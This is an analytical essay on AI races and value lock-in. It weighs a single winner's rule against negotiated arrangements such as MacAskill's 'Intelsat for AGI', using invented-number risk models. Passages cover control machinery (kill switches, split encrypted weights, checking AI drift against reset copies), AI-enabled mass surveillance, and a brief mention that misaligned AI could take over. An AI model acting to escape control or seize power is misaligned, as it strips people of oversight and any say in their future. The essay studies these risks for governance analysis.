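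Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described a similar acceleration across the industry, starting around the summer of 2026, and attributes it mainly to AI's growing ability to build its successors. *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs* (rahulxyz, 2026) quotes the remark and advises readers to ignore what AI companies say about risk, since they kept releasing stronger models after calling for a slower pace. Those releases are a reason to doubt the companies' intentions, but they give little reason to doubt the acceleration.

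Google DeepMind's evidence is mixed. In October it reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. At the end of November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The October finding deserves more weight because it rests on a measured index, while Kavukcuoglu gave an overall impression. Still, if research is speeding up at OpenAI but not at Google, a gap between them would begin this way.

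So far no such gap has appeared among the leading companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, noted in November that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one broad capability index and was three points behind on another. This counts against the idea that faster research has already put one company far ahead. It is weaker evidence about the future, because on Cotra's account the gap becomes dramatic only around the point where AI matches human researchers. A company may also be further ahead than its released models show, since it can keep its best system for its own use.

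The gap between countries matters more than the gap between companies. Anthropic and OpenAI are both American, and the US government could take control of either or both, so a close race between them does not stop the United States from winning. The best models with downloadable weights are Chinese and some months behind the leading American models. In December, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #197* that American firms' closed models had a large lead, and suggested that some new AI capabilities would be more frightening without that lead.

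Developers behind the leader can build on downloadable models. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Amazon's downloadable model Ergo passed 65% of tasks on one of the company's coding tests, compared with 85% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, at a tenth of the cost. But using AI to do research is expensive. Udinmwen reports that some researchers at OpenAI use up to $23,000 worth of agents a day. If progress depends on running huge numbers of AI researchers, a rival with an equally good model but a tenth of the chips would still fall behind.

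A single winner is therefore a serious possibility, and it would more likely be a state than a company. But the evidence does not support the claim that one would emerge by default. The best sign that a single winner was becoming more likely would be two competitors whose releases stay three months apart while the gap in their systems' capabilities keeps growing.

### Lock-in without a winner

An AI race could lead to lock-in even if nobody wins it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control even if no company, state or AI system seizes it.

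"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies and governments serve people partly because people steer them, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't work without people. About 60% of American national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, so firms have to employ people and make what consumers want. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator depends on police who could refuse an order. If AI does all of this work, institutions lose much less by neglecting people.

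Competition would push them in that direction. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision loses business to one that lets AI decide. Countries face the same pressure in defence and economic planning. Each step can make sense to the people who take it, and for a long time they may grow richer. At this stage, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth but steadily lose influence over where the economy is going. In the worse stage, absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

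Voters could in principle stop this while they still had power, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence in one area spills over into others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend those profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI to recommend, draft and interpret laws. Protest would achieve less against a state that could predict it and no longer needed the protesters' labour.

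One historical comparison is with states that live on oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to citizens because they don't depend on taxing them. But Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and it kept them. Rules about who owns AI and who receives its profits might similarly help protect democratic institutions if countries adopted them early.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If AI progress stalled while people still did much of the work, institutions would continue to need them. Kulveit and colleagues describe a mechanism but don't estimate its probability, and when they wrote, American workers' share of income had been remarkably stable for over a century. A sustained fall in that share would be early evidence that the process they describe had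 begun.

Lock-in through gradual disempowerment also complicates the case for binding. Kulveit and colleagues argue that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent it, because the harm comes from what firms and states have an incentive to ask for. A narrow safety specification that banned weapons work and unauthorised self-improvement would not change those incentives. The formula for comparing the two risks assumes that a successful bargain replaces the risk L with the smaller risk b. If the bargain does not reduce the risk of gradual disempowerment, b has to include that risk. In the earlier example with invented numbers, L was 0.25 and b was 0.15, so adding 0.05 to b would halve the benefit of a successful bargain, from 0.10 to 0.05.

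A stable standoff between blocs is the other main way to get lock-in without a winner. If Fearon is right that nuclear powers will stay vulnerable to each other whatever AI can do, none of them can conquer another. Fearon also guesses that AI would favour defence in conventional war, because attackers crossing open ground would be exposed to more accurate fire. Either mutual nuclear vulnerability or an advantage for defenders could produce the lasting division of territory that MacAskill describes. Inside each bloc, the government could use AI for policing and surveillance, and would no longer have to worry about soldiers refusing orders.

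North Korea illustrates both effects. Its weapons help a weak state resist a far stronger one, and they also protect a dictatorship from overthrow by outsiders. The reasons to think a single winner is less likely are therefore also reasons to think bad regimes are more likely to last. Suppose Fearon's argument persuades someone to lower w from 0.3 to 0.1, but also to raise m, the chance of lock-in without a winner, from 0.1 to 0.2. With e still at 0.6, the total risk of declining to bind falls only from 0.25 to 0.24.

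## How would a winner make its rule last, and would it want to?

If a race leaves one winner, the risk of lock-in depends on e, the chance that the winner entrenches its terms. The winner would need both the means and the will to do so. If the means had a 75% chance of working and the winner had an 80% chance of using them, e would be 0.6, as in the earlier example with invented numbers. Researchers have studied the means much more carefully than the will.

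### The machinery of permanent rule

The fullest account is Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, in which Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman ask what would be feasible once AI can do any job a person can. They imagine an institution that dominates the world militarily and economically and wants to keep the same goals indefinitely.

The institution would store its goals in minds as well as documents. Written rules leave gaps, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology they never imagined. An AI system could spend a long time questioning the founders about hard cases, then judge new cases as they would have. If human brains could be emulated in software, the founders could store emulations of themselves.

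Digital data can last because computers can correct errors in it. If each bit in a copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of going wrong between checks, a majority vote among three copies gets a bit wrong only about three times in a million, because at least two copies must fail together. With five copies, it happens about once in a hundred million. Running a mind takes more redundancy than storing one, but the redundancy needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. A computation of a million trillion steps therefore needs only about one and a half times as much redundancy per step as a computation of a trillion.

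This arithmetic assumes that copies fail independently, but a single meteor could destroy every copy in a building. The institution would therefore keep copies around the world, so that only a global disaster could destroy them all.

A working AI system's goals may change even if the original is stored perfectly. AI systems that run a government have to learn, and learning may change their goals if those goals are entangled with everything else they know, as human values seem to be. Finnveden and colleagues suggest checking the working systems against reset copies of the original. Imagine that the founders wanted to preserve democracy, and that two centuries later a digital person makes a thousand copies of itself and claims a thousand votes. The institution starts several fresh copies of the original AI judge, gives each the facts in a different order, and compares their rulings. If the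 rulings depend on the order, something other than the founders' goal is determining them. The institution can then pick a safe option and keep its systems away from the arguments that caused the inconsistency. In the extreme case, it could ban philosophy or stop technological progress so that no new questions arise.

The winner would use less intensive checks for routine work, such as frequent resets and majority votes among similar systems. Voting removes only random drift. If the same experience pushes every system in the same direction, they will all agree on the wrong answer, so comparing them with copies that never had that experience matters more.

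In MacAskill's version, a hegemon trains an AGI to understand a constitution and gives it the goal of enforcing it. The AGI might run the country itself, or it might act as a final court while every military and police robot obeys the constitution and prevents anyone from building robots that don't. If anyone doubts whether these systems have drifted, the hegemon reloads the original AGI to decide. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who fills the Politburo, the army and the police with copies of his own mind.

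Machines would also replace the people whose refusal to cooperate can bring a government down. *How to make the future better* argues that human labour would become worthless soon after AGI, in which case a general strike wouldn't hurt the regime either.

That leaves active resistance, which the institution could prevent by watching everyone. According to Finnveden and colleagues, renting roughly as much computing power as a human brain uses cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, having an AI watch each person around the clock would cost about $88,000 per person a year. For eight billion people, that comes to about $700 trillion a year, several times the world's annual output. But the price of computation has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. If it fell tenfold per decade for two decades, the total would drop to about $7 trillion a year, and AI would probably have made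 the world much richer by then. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution could manage with far less surveillance, because it would mainly need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power, or leaving for parts of space it didn't control.

### Why earlier regimes ended

Rulers have wanted permanent rule before and failed to get it. Finnveden and colleagues discuss four causes of past instability and argue that AI could remove or weaken each one.

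| Cause of change | Example | What a winner could do |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Defeat in war ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years | Leave no foreign power able to intervene |
| Death and succession | Communist ideology shifted in the Soviet Union and China when leaders died | End ageing, or give power to AI systems that don't age |
| New technology | The printing press helped Protestantism to spread | Control research, or stay too far ahead for any invention to matter |
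| Rebellion | Soldiers join a coup, or decline to stop one | Replace soldiers and police with loyal AI |

Outsiders can also change a regime without invading it. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier.

It is unclear how much succession matters. Caplan thinks it was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist states. But the researcher Anders Sandberg found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing, presumably because something else would soon end the dictator's rule. A ruler with a human army would therefore gain little from immortality. A winner has to remove most of the things that could end its rule together, so control of the army and the absence of rivals matter more than long life.

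### How sure is anyone that this would work?

Finnveden and colleagues are confident that an institution could preserve detailed values as information, and that a dominant institution could fend off disasters and rivals. They are less certain that an institution could align AI with its goals and keep it aligned. They know of no convincing objection, but they can't identify and rule out every possible source of drift.

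A dominant ruler would have an easier alignment problem than a company in a race. It would need only human-level AI, and without competitors it could use slow and expensive alignment methods. But it would first have to survive the race. If alignment were still unsolved when AI came into wide use, Finnveden and colleagues would expect misaligned AI to take over, which would also create a lasting regime.

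Their main doubt about defence concerns cybersecurity, because a hack might do worldwide damage in a centralised world but not in a divided one. Keeping many copies doesn't help much, since identical copies have the same flaws.

They are most confident that a civilisation could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could do so by stagnating completely. Leaving aside an encounter with aliens, they also think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years. Doubts about such long periods are little comfort when comparing a winner's rule with a treaty, because a regime that lasted only three hundred years would deny ten generations any say in how they lived and could do a great deal of permanent damage.

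In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky lists lock-in among the weakest parts of a wider argument that this century may be the most important in history. Karnofsky thinks technology could largely remove death, generational change, disorder and natural disasters as sources of instability. But competition between societies could remain one, since even a government with total control at home can be attacked from outside. It might end if one power dominated, if the great powers divided up space between them, or if territory in space proved easy to defend. Karnofsky is "far from confident in the thinking here".

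This is mainly a doubt about whether there will be a single winner, because competition between societies stops once one power has beaten all the others. Karnofsky also points out that competition might not keep the future open, because it could fill the galaxy with whatever beings are most aggressive and hardest-working.

In their summary, Finnveden and colleagues imagine that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up a permanent institution and give it the power to defend itself. Schliesser replies in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, a review on the blog Crooked Timber, that this assumes something close to world peace at a time when climate change is putting great powers under growing strain. This is a good objection to a permanent world order founded by consent. It is weaker against a race winner, who wouldn't need anyone's agreement, and Schliesser notes that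 most of MacAskill's own examples of long-lasting values spread by conquest.

Schliesser also complains that MacAskill treats technology as the cause of lock-in and neglects institutions. Writing preserved old ideas, but it also led to a great many new ones. AI could do the same, depending on who controlled it and what checks they faced. This is a reason to doubt that AI would produce lock-in on its own, but a ruler who wanted lock-in and had already removed the institutions that might object might still succeed.

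The hardest objection to answer is Hanson's. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he doubts that an AGI would keep its values in a separate module that learning leaves untouched. Finnveden and colleagues accept that AI values may not be separable, and rely on resets and supervision to catch any drift. But a judge that has been reset must learn about the changed world before ruling on it, and the more the world has changed, the more the ruling depends on who briefs the judge. The institution can reduce this problem by stopping change, but it would give up growth and discovery. Nobody has tested such a system even for a decade. It seems that a determined winner could probably make a regime last for centuries, but it is much less certain that the winner's goals would survive intact.

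### Would a winner use the machinery?

Karnofsky points out that a government able to lock in its rule might choose not to. But he thinks a society has to keep choosing to leave its future open, while a few years under a government that wants lock-in could settle that future permanently.

A ruler can lean strongly towards restraint and still leave a large risk of permanent rule. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an undecided ruler has a 1% chance each year of making the regime irreversible and a 3% chance of handing power back. One of these will happen eventually, and in about one case in four the regime will become permanent before power is handed back. The long-run risk would be higher if a later government could seize power again after a handover.

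MacAskill gives several reasons to expect rulers to entrench their power. Whatever people value, holding power helps them to protect it. Liberal and fascist governments alike might even think it irresponsible to give up power, for fear that the other side could take over later. Longer lives would give rulers a selfish reason too, because they could expect to enjoy their power for centuries. Rulers have also often suppressed rival ideas. In the thirteenth century Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe.

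*Extreme concentration of power over ASI* (artificial superintelligence) takes the most optimistic view of a winner's motives. It argues that historical rulers behaved badly mainly because they were insecure, greedy or badly informed. A king who might die under torture if overthrown has reason to be ruthless. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would be safe, could make everyone rich while giving up almost nothing, and could get honest advice on request. Under these conditions, the essay argues, most people would gradually become better. It gives a 90% to 99% chance of good or very good results if one powerful person gains control, and a 1% to 10% chance of very bad ones.

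The essay presents these claims as guesses. It is right that past tyrants are an imperfect guide to a ruler with nothing to fear, but safety only removes some reasons for cruelty and doesn't give the ruler a reason to reflect. A reader of the companion debate, *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey*, replies that comfort tends to make people complacent, and that people often improve because something in their lives has gone wrong. A ruler with endless entertainment might never ask for moral advice, or might first ask the AI for a strange change of personality that made them less likely to seek it. The advice would also depend on the AI, which could steer the ruler towards a religion as easily as towards the outlook the essay predicts.

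MacAskill thinks the people most likely to become global dictators are more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. Moral progress also often comes from having to defend one's views in open debate, which a dictator could avoid. The optimistic estimate therefore seems far too high, though nobody has good evidence for a precise alternative.

Even if the optimistic essay were right, most of humanity would have lost control of its future. People might live very well under a kind ruler who never gave up power, which would make lock-in less harmful, but they couldn't change anything the ruler wanted to keep.

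### Entrenchment without a decision

A winner might end up ruling indefinitely without ever deciding to. Finnveden and colleagues point out that it could begin by investing in a few decades of stability, then extend that period as its technology improved and it grew surer of its values. The first investments might seem like ordinary prudence. If AI speeds up research and politics, a single human lifetime could contain as many wars and shifts of power as several centuries do now, so leaders would need a much more stable society just to survive. Surveillance against homemade bioweapons could also protect the government from its opponents. Once a regime had made these investments, making itself last ten times longer might take few additional resources.

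MacAskill uses "lock-in escape velocity" for the point at which each period in power lets a government secure a longer one. If the periods last 10 years, 20, 40 and so on, and the government has a 10% chance of falling in each, it has about a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, or roughly 10,000 years, and it will fall eventually. If it also uses each period to halve the risk in the next, the risks are 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on. Its chance of never falling is then about 81%, even though it only ever plans one period ahead.

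This makes promises of temporary rule hard to trust, even when they are sincere. A winner who took emergency powers for ten years would spend those years building the means to keep them, and at the end would probably still face some danger that seemed to justify another term. Outsiders who waited for the regime to announce that it had become permanent might wait until they could no longer act.

### Flexible for the ruler and fixed for everyone else

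Finnveden and colleagues note that an institution can be stable against everything except certain people's decisions. A winner's regime could easily take this form. If the AI took its final orders from the winning project's governing board, the board could abolish or restore laws at will, while everyone else would have practically no power to change them.

The four questions about entrenchment help to separate this kind of regime from MacAskill's AI-enforced constitution. If the AI obeys a ruler, only the ruler can change the arrangement, and can do so by giving an order. It lasts until the ruler changes their mind, dies or loses control of the AI. It could cover every part of life, including who may speak to the ruler. If the AI enforces a fixed constitution instead, even the person who wrote it may be unable to change it. The constitution could last as long as the machinery works, but it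 need only cover what the text mentions, so a short one might leave people free in most respects.

A ruler has reasons to prefer an AI that obeys orders to one bound by fixed rules. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI* doubts that someone with secure power would commit to a fixed path, because that would mean giving up freedom. Keeping that freedom makes a ruler's worst decisions easier to reverse, but only if the ruler comes to regret them. However, if an AI obeys one person, others could gain control of it by deceiving or coercing that person. A ruler might make the rules permanent to remove that danger, or to prevent a successor from undoing them. A small group in power would have a further motive, since each member would want protection against the others. Each might then hold a veto, which would make the regime hard to change from inside as well as outside.

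### Would a winner bind itself?

Victors have sometimes limited their own power. In *After Victory*, the political scientist G. John Ikenberry studies the settlements that followed major wars, including those of 1815, 1919 and 1945. He argues that powerful states try to build stable and cooperative relations, and that the kind of order they get depends on how well they can make commitments and restrain their power.

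In *Power and liberal order*, Ikenberry (2005) explains that after the Second World War the United States agreed to work through shared institutions such as NATO, and its allies accepted American leadership in return. Working through these institutions made American behaviour more predictable and gave the allies a chance to influence it. The historian Roland (2003) quotes a passage from *After Victory*, according to which these restraints made American power so durable and acceptable.

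Restraint of this kind can also entrench a leader's power. A leading state that expects to decline can use its strength to write rules that will still favour it when it is weaker. It gives up some freedom of action in exchange for longer influence. People living under such an order still gain a good deal, because they have some say in it and the leader is less likely to use force against them.

It is also unclear how much the institutions restrain anyone. *The Problem of International Order Revisited* (Schweller 2001) praises Ikenberry's account but doubts that institutions effectively limit a dominant state. Ikenberry concedes that the actual limits on American policy in postwar Europe were minimal. A leading state can also turn against its own institutions. *Reflections on After Victory* (2019) describes the Trump administration's approach to the postwar order as a "radical assault".

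Ikenberry's comparison of Europe and East Asia suggests that the winner of an AI race might not want to bind itself once it no longer needed anyone's cooperation. In Europe, the United States wanted to unite the continent, support democratic governments and hold back communism. It couldn't do all this by force, so it had to bargain. In East Asia, where it was more dominant and wanted less, it mostly made separate deals with individual countries, which left it freer to act. The comparison isn't a clean test, because Europe also had several states of similar size that could form an alliance more easily. But the pattern is what one would expect if leading states restrain themselves mainly to get help.

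Ikenberry gives three reasons for the United States to keep working through shared rules even without a rival. Its economy depends on other countries, it will want protection when its power declines, and its political tradition favours the rule of law. A race winner with a fully automated economy might not need foreign workers or markets. It might not expect to decline either, and Ikenberry accepts that a leading state that expected to dominate forever would have an incentive to reduce its commitments. A winner with the machinery described above would have better grounds for expecting permanent dominance than any state in history.

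That leaves political tradition, which depends on who wins. An elected government with working courts and a free press might restrain itself out of conviction, or because its voters insisted. Ikenberry also thinks that open government makes a powerful state's promises easier to believe. The National Interest's *Pushing Restraint*, a critical review, replies that Britain was hardly a democracy when it helped to shape the settlement of 1815, so democracy may not be essential. But Britain still needed its allies then. A secretive company or an autocrat with a loyal machine army would not need allies and would have no tradition of restraint.

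A country therefore has the most reason to accept limits before the race is over. If it is only slightly ahead, it may still depend on foreign chips, fear that its rivals will catch up, or worry about nuclear retaliation. But promises it makes then will protect other countries later only if it can't cancel them once it no longer needs anyone.

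## Would a negotiated bargain entrench less than a winner's rule?

A country that accepts limits while it still needs partners will do so as part of a bargain, and its partners will want a way to enforce it. Such a bargain could be hard to take over and also hard to change. Most arguments for sharing control of AGI are about takeover, so this section starts there.

### Why sharing control might help

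A president who controls the first AGI can single-handedly turn it to autocratic ends. If several governments share control and one becomes authoritarian, the others can still refuse to go along. This is the main reason MacAskill and Hadshar would prefer a multilateral project to a purely American one.

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, MacAskill expects member governments to insist on checks and balances, because each will fear that another could use the project to disempower it. A country building AGI alone would face no such demands. MacAskill adds that few leaders of democracies want to be autocrats, so the median leader in a group is less likely to want autocracy than a leader picked at random. If each of nine leaders had an independent 20% chance of wanting to be an autocrat, the chance that a majority did would be about 2%.

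MacAskill and Hadshar also want the decision-makers to hold many different moral views. If powerful people disagree about ethics, at least some of them are likely to be thoughtful, and they can make compromises that give each side much of what it cares about. They think most of the gain comes from replacing one ruler with a broad coalition. A coalition that represents a hundred million people raises the number represented by eight orders of magnitude, and going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion adds only about one more.

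Counting people this way makes a coalition of rich democracies look more diverse than it would be, because its citizens would take part through a handful of governments that share many assumptions. A moral tradition with most of its followers in India or Nigeria might gain almost nothing as the count rises through its first eight orders of magnitude. The coalition still seems to offer a real gain over a single ruler, because governments that disagree have to justify themselves to each other.

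### Intelsat for AGI

The most complete design for a coalition of this kind is MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI", from January 2026. It is named after the organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. MacAskill presents it as work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong.

Nine countries would found the project. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share sensitive intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to making advanced chips. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI and would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Members would agree not to train frontier models outside the project without permission.

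Votes would depend on equity. The United States would have 52%, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries "in good standing", meaning those that have verifiably neither trained very large models without permission nor attacked a member. The project would sell the last 23% in stages to other countries and to companies, but companies would get no votes.

Major decisions need the support of two-thirds of both the votes and the founders. These decisions include releasing model weights, changing the AI's goals, choosing which company builds the AGI, deciding when to deploy a model, and amending the treaty. One suggested limit on the AI's goals is that it must not be loyal to any single country or person.

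MacAskill proposes physical and technical safeguards in addition to votes. Half of the project's computers would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of all founding countries would have access to kill switches. Each founding country would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. These measures are meant to guard against the United States trying to seize the data centres once AGI exists.

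Split weights and kill switches may not be enough. Chips generally have to decrypt a model's weights to run it. Once the founders had unlocked the AGI for everyday use, a working copy would be running in the United States, and the kill switches would have to work against a host government that had had years to prepare. MacAskill proposes splitting the weights only if it is technically feasible. If the AGI ran much of the economy, any government with a kill switch could also demand a great deal in return for not using it.

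Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the core idea as giving other countries meaningful influence over a small number of decisions while the United States runs the project day to day. This makes the plan more attractive to the US government and less likely to get stuck in bureaucracy, but it also leaves most of the power with the United States.

### How many leaders would have to collude?

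In MacAskill and Hadshar's toy model, requiring four leaders to collude cuts the risk from 20% to 0.16%, but only if their aims are independent.

Suppose each leader still has a 20% chance overall, but in 5% of cases a common cause turns all of them at once. It might be a depression, a war scare or a political movement that spreads across borders. In the other 95% of cases, each leader must then have about a 15.8% chance to keep the total at 20%. The chance that n leaders all turn is

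0.05 + 0.95 × 0.158ⁿ

| Leaders who must agree | Chance if their aims are independent | Chance with the common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 7.4% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 5.0% |

Sharing control still cuts the risk by about three quarters, but almost all of that reduction comes from the first few partners. Adding more democracies of the same kind helps very little. A member whose politics shifted independently of the others' would help much more, even if the founders found it hard to work with.

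The model also treats all leaders with autocratic aims as allies. Two would-be dictators usually each want to be the one in charge, so they may not be able to agree on a single ruler. They might find it much easier to agree that each should rule at home without interference. That outcome could be just as permanent for citizens of either country as rule by a single dictator.

In the Intelsat design, the number of leaders who must collude depends on the decision. The United States has 52% of the votes, so its president can decide alone anything that needs only a simple majority, and the chance goes back up to 20%. MacAskill's argument about the leader in the middle also fails here, because the United States always casts the median vote. Changing what the AI is loyal to would take the United States and at least five of the other eight founders. If the leaders' aims are independent, the chance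 of that is about 0.2%, close to the original toy model. With the common cause, it is about 5% again.

Even the 0.2% depends on a requirement that two-thirds of the founders approve major decisions. MacAskill's summary of the proposal includes this requirement, but the draft treaty in its appendix requires only two-thirds of the votes. Under the draft, the United States would need fewer than 15 percentage points of the vote beyond its own share, and 23 are for sale. If an autocracy bought 15 of them, it and an American president with similar ambitions could rewrite the treaty without consulting Britain or Japan.

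How the members count votes also matters. If companies bought 22 of the 23 points, and the members left these voteless shares out of the total, the United States would hold 52 of 78 votes, which is exactly two-thirds and enough to amend the draft treaty alone. The same problem could arise at the start, before anyone had bought the shares on sale. A sentence or two would fix both gaps, but they show how easily one country could gain control of a bargain among nine.

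The 20% is a guess. One reader of MacAskill and Hadshar's note points out that nobody has tested democratic government when elected officials could seize so much power so quickly. If that temptation raised each leader's chance of having autocratic aims to 40%, the chance that four independent leaders all had them would be 2.6%, sixteen times the earlier figure.

### Who could change the bargain?

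The four questions about entrenchment bring out the differences between this design and the rule of a winner whose AI obeys orders.

| Question | Winner with an obedient AI | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change it? | The ruler | For major matters, the United States with at least five other founders |
| By what procedure? | An order | Two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders |
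| How long does it last? | Until the ruler changes course, dies or loses control of the AI | The parties must make definitive arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever is sooner |
| What does it cover? | Whatever the ruler chooses | The development of AGI, and whatever the project uses AGI to control |

The other shareholders together have 48% of the votes, so they could never reach two-thirds without the United States. It could block any amendment, including one that reduced its own share, and so would keep its position even if its economy or its lead in AI shrank.

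MacAskill and Hadshar favor fixed voting weights because they expect that populations could grow extremely fast after AGI, when people could create digital citizens. If votes followed population, the country that grew fastest could take control. They also reject one vote per country, since about a hundred small states would each have at least a hundred times as many votes per person as the United States. But they accept that fixed weights could eventually become very disproportionate. The rule that prevents a takeover through population growth would also prevent justified changes in the balance of power.

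The two-thirds rule does not make every change difficult. Suppose a serious flaw is discovered, and each government independently has an 80% chance of supporting a repair. A single ruler with the same judgement would make the repair 80% of the time. The United States and at least five of the other eight founders, enough to pass it under the two-thirds rule, would agree about 75% of the time. If all nine had to consent, the repair would pass only 13% of the time. On these invented numbers, the two-thirds rule gives up very little flexibility in return for cutting the chance of a takeover from 20% to 0.2%, while requiring unanimity would give up much more.

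This calculation assumes that the members want to fix the flaw. If a rule harmed outsiders and enriched the founders, each founder might have only a 20% chance of supporting a repair, and the repair would then pass about 0.2% of the time. The bargain would correct mistakes that hurt its members much more readily than mistakes that hurt outsiders.

Outsiders would gain more from the bargain than from a selfish winner. Countries in good standing would get cheap but restricted access to the AI, the right to trade in AI products, and a fair share of newly valuable resources. They would also divide the reserved 10% of equity, half equally among countries and half by population. India, with more than a sixth of the world's people, would receive roughly 1% of all equity. Many of these countries would have no seat on the governing board, because a seat requires more than 1% of the investment in the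 project.

Members would also promise not to use AI to violate these countries' sovereignty. But a country would lose this promise, along with other benefits, if the members decided it was no longer in good standing. An outsider's protection therefore depends on the approval of the governments it needs protection from. The outsider is safer than under a single ruler only in that several founders would have to turn against it.

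MacAskill acknowledges that the group of founders is unrepresentative, and unjust to most of the world's population, but thinks it may be the only feasible alternative to one country making every decision. He lists five aims for an international project in rough order of importance, and avoiding the lock-in of major decisions comes last, qualified by "where possible".

### Could a bargain last longer than a conquest?

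In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden and colleagues imagine a long-lasting institution that starts from an agreement among most of the world's economic and military powers. A successful negotiation over AI could meet this condition more fully than many conquests would.

Rivals also have a reason, which a single ruler lacks, to build an AI that nobody can redirect. A ruler can keep the power to override the AI, because that power threatens nobody the ruler cares about. Two rivals who distrust each other can't let either side hold it. To each side, the safest enforcer is one that its rival can never redirect, and the simplest way to give both sides that is to build an AI that neither they nor anyone else can redirect. MacAskill accepts in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* that AI could enforce a treaty between two countries indefinitely.

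Even a modest treaty might create much of what permanent rule would require. A treaty that began as a ban on a single weapon might leave behind inspectors, surveillance and armed AI systems that a later coalition could use for any purpose.

These are good reasons to fear some bargains, but they do not show that a winner's rule would entrench less. A dominant institution could use the same machinery whether it came to power by agreement or by winning a race. But under a bargain, several parties would have to consent to permanence, and any of them might refuse.

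Rivals can also protect themselves without making a treaty permanent. They could build an enforcer that ignores orders from either side alone but accepts changes that both approve. This would protect each side from the other's defection while still letting them correct mistakes together. MacAskill adds that countries would probably want some AI-enforced treaties, to avoid the waste of war and economic conflict, but that these need not last indefinitely. A treaty that covered very little, such as a ban on one class of weapon, would leave most future decisions open even if it never ended.

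A world without any binding rule may not stay open. Finnveden and colleagues argue that if there is a fixed chance each year of entering some stable state, society will eventually enter one. At 1% a year, the chance of avoiding it for a century is 37%. A lasting ban on seizing permanent power could therefore leave more options open than having no ban at all. Its enforcers might be the first to break it, so they should have no more power than the ban requires. For example, they wouldn't need an army to inspect large data centres.

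### A world with nothing outside it

Bostrom's warning that a bad singleton has nothing outside it applies to any worldwide arrangement. The chapter *The totalitarian threat* (Caplan, 2008) explains why this matters. Caplan had summarised the argument on the economics website Econlib in 2005.

A totalitarian regime survives its founders only if their successors still believe in it. As long as freer societies exist, the regime has to let some of its future leaders learn about them, since a country that cuts itself off falls dangerously behind its rivals. Some of those future leaders then lose faith, as Soviet party members did. A world government, with no rivals to fall behind, could keep its future leaders from learning about alternatives. Caplan therefore considers movement towards world government the main political danger, and any technology that solves the problem of succession the main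 technological one.

On Econlib (2008), Caplan quotes the chapter's estimate that a totalitarian world government has a 5% chance of emerging in the next thousand years and lasting for a thousand or more. He warns that people who turn to world government to deal with global catastrophic risks could be preparing the way for something worse. His warning applies directly to a safety agreement, which governments would justify as a way to deal with such a risk.

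The Cato Institute stresses that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet". When people can leave, a government that drives away its scientists or taxpayers also has a reason to reform.

Both of Caplan's dangers are worse under a race winner. The winner would leave no independent society to learn from, and it could solve the problem of succession with AI that never ages. The loss of independent societies is therefore a poor reason to prefer a winner's rule to a bargain, though it is a better reason to decline to bind AI by agreement if a race would leave several independent powers.

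A narrow bargain, such as one that only required inspections of the largest training runs, would leave most differences between countries in place. But no country would be following a different rule on the subject the bargain covered. If every country banned a kind of AI that would have been safe, none could show the others what they were missing. The parties could reduce this problem by letting some members run supervised experiments under different rules. A coalition that left several powers out would allow more comparisons between rules, but those powers might continue the race. Under the Intelsat plan, members would try to prevent this by excluding from AI-related trade any country that trained large models without permission. The more effective this pressure was, the fewer countries would be left following different rules.

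### Protection for whoever is ahead

An agreement might also protect the companies and countries that lead when it takes effect. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) argues that a warning from Anthropic should be taken seriously but not used as cover for entrenching American laboratories or escalating rivalry with Beijing. The general problem of rules favoring incumbents is older. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* observes that leading AI companies often write regulation as well as benefit from it.

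By the autumn of 2026 this had become a legal dispute in the United States. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law so they could slow development together. In business, a moat is whatever keeps competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse but propose a way to structure safety talks.

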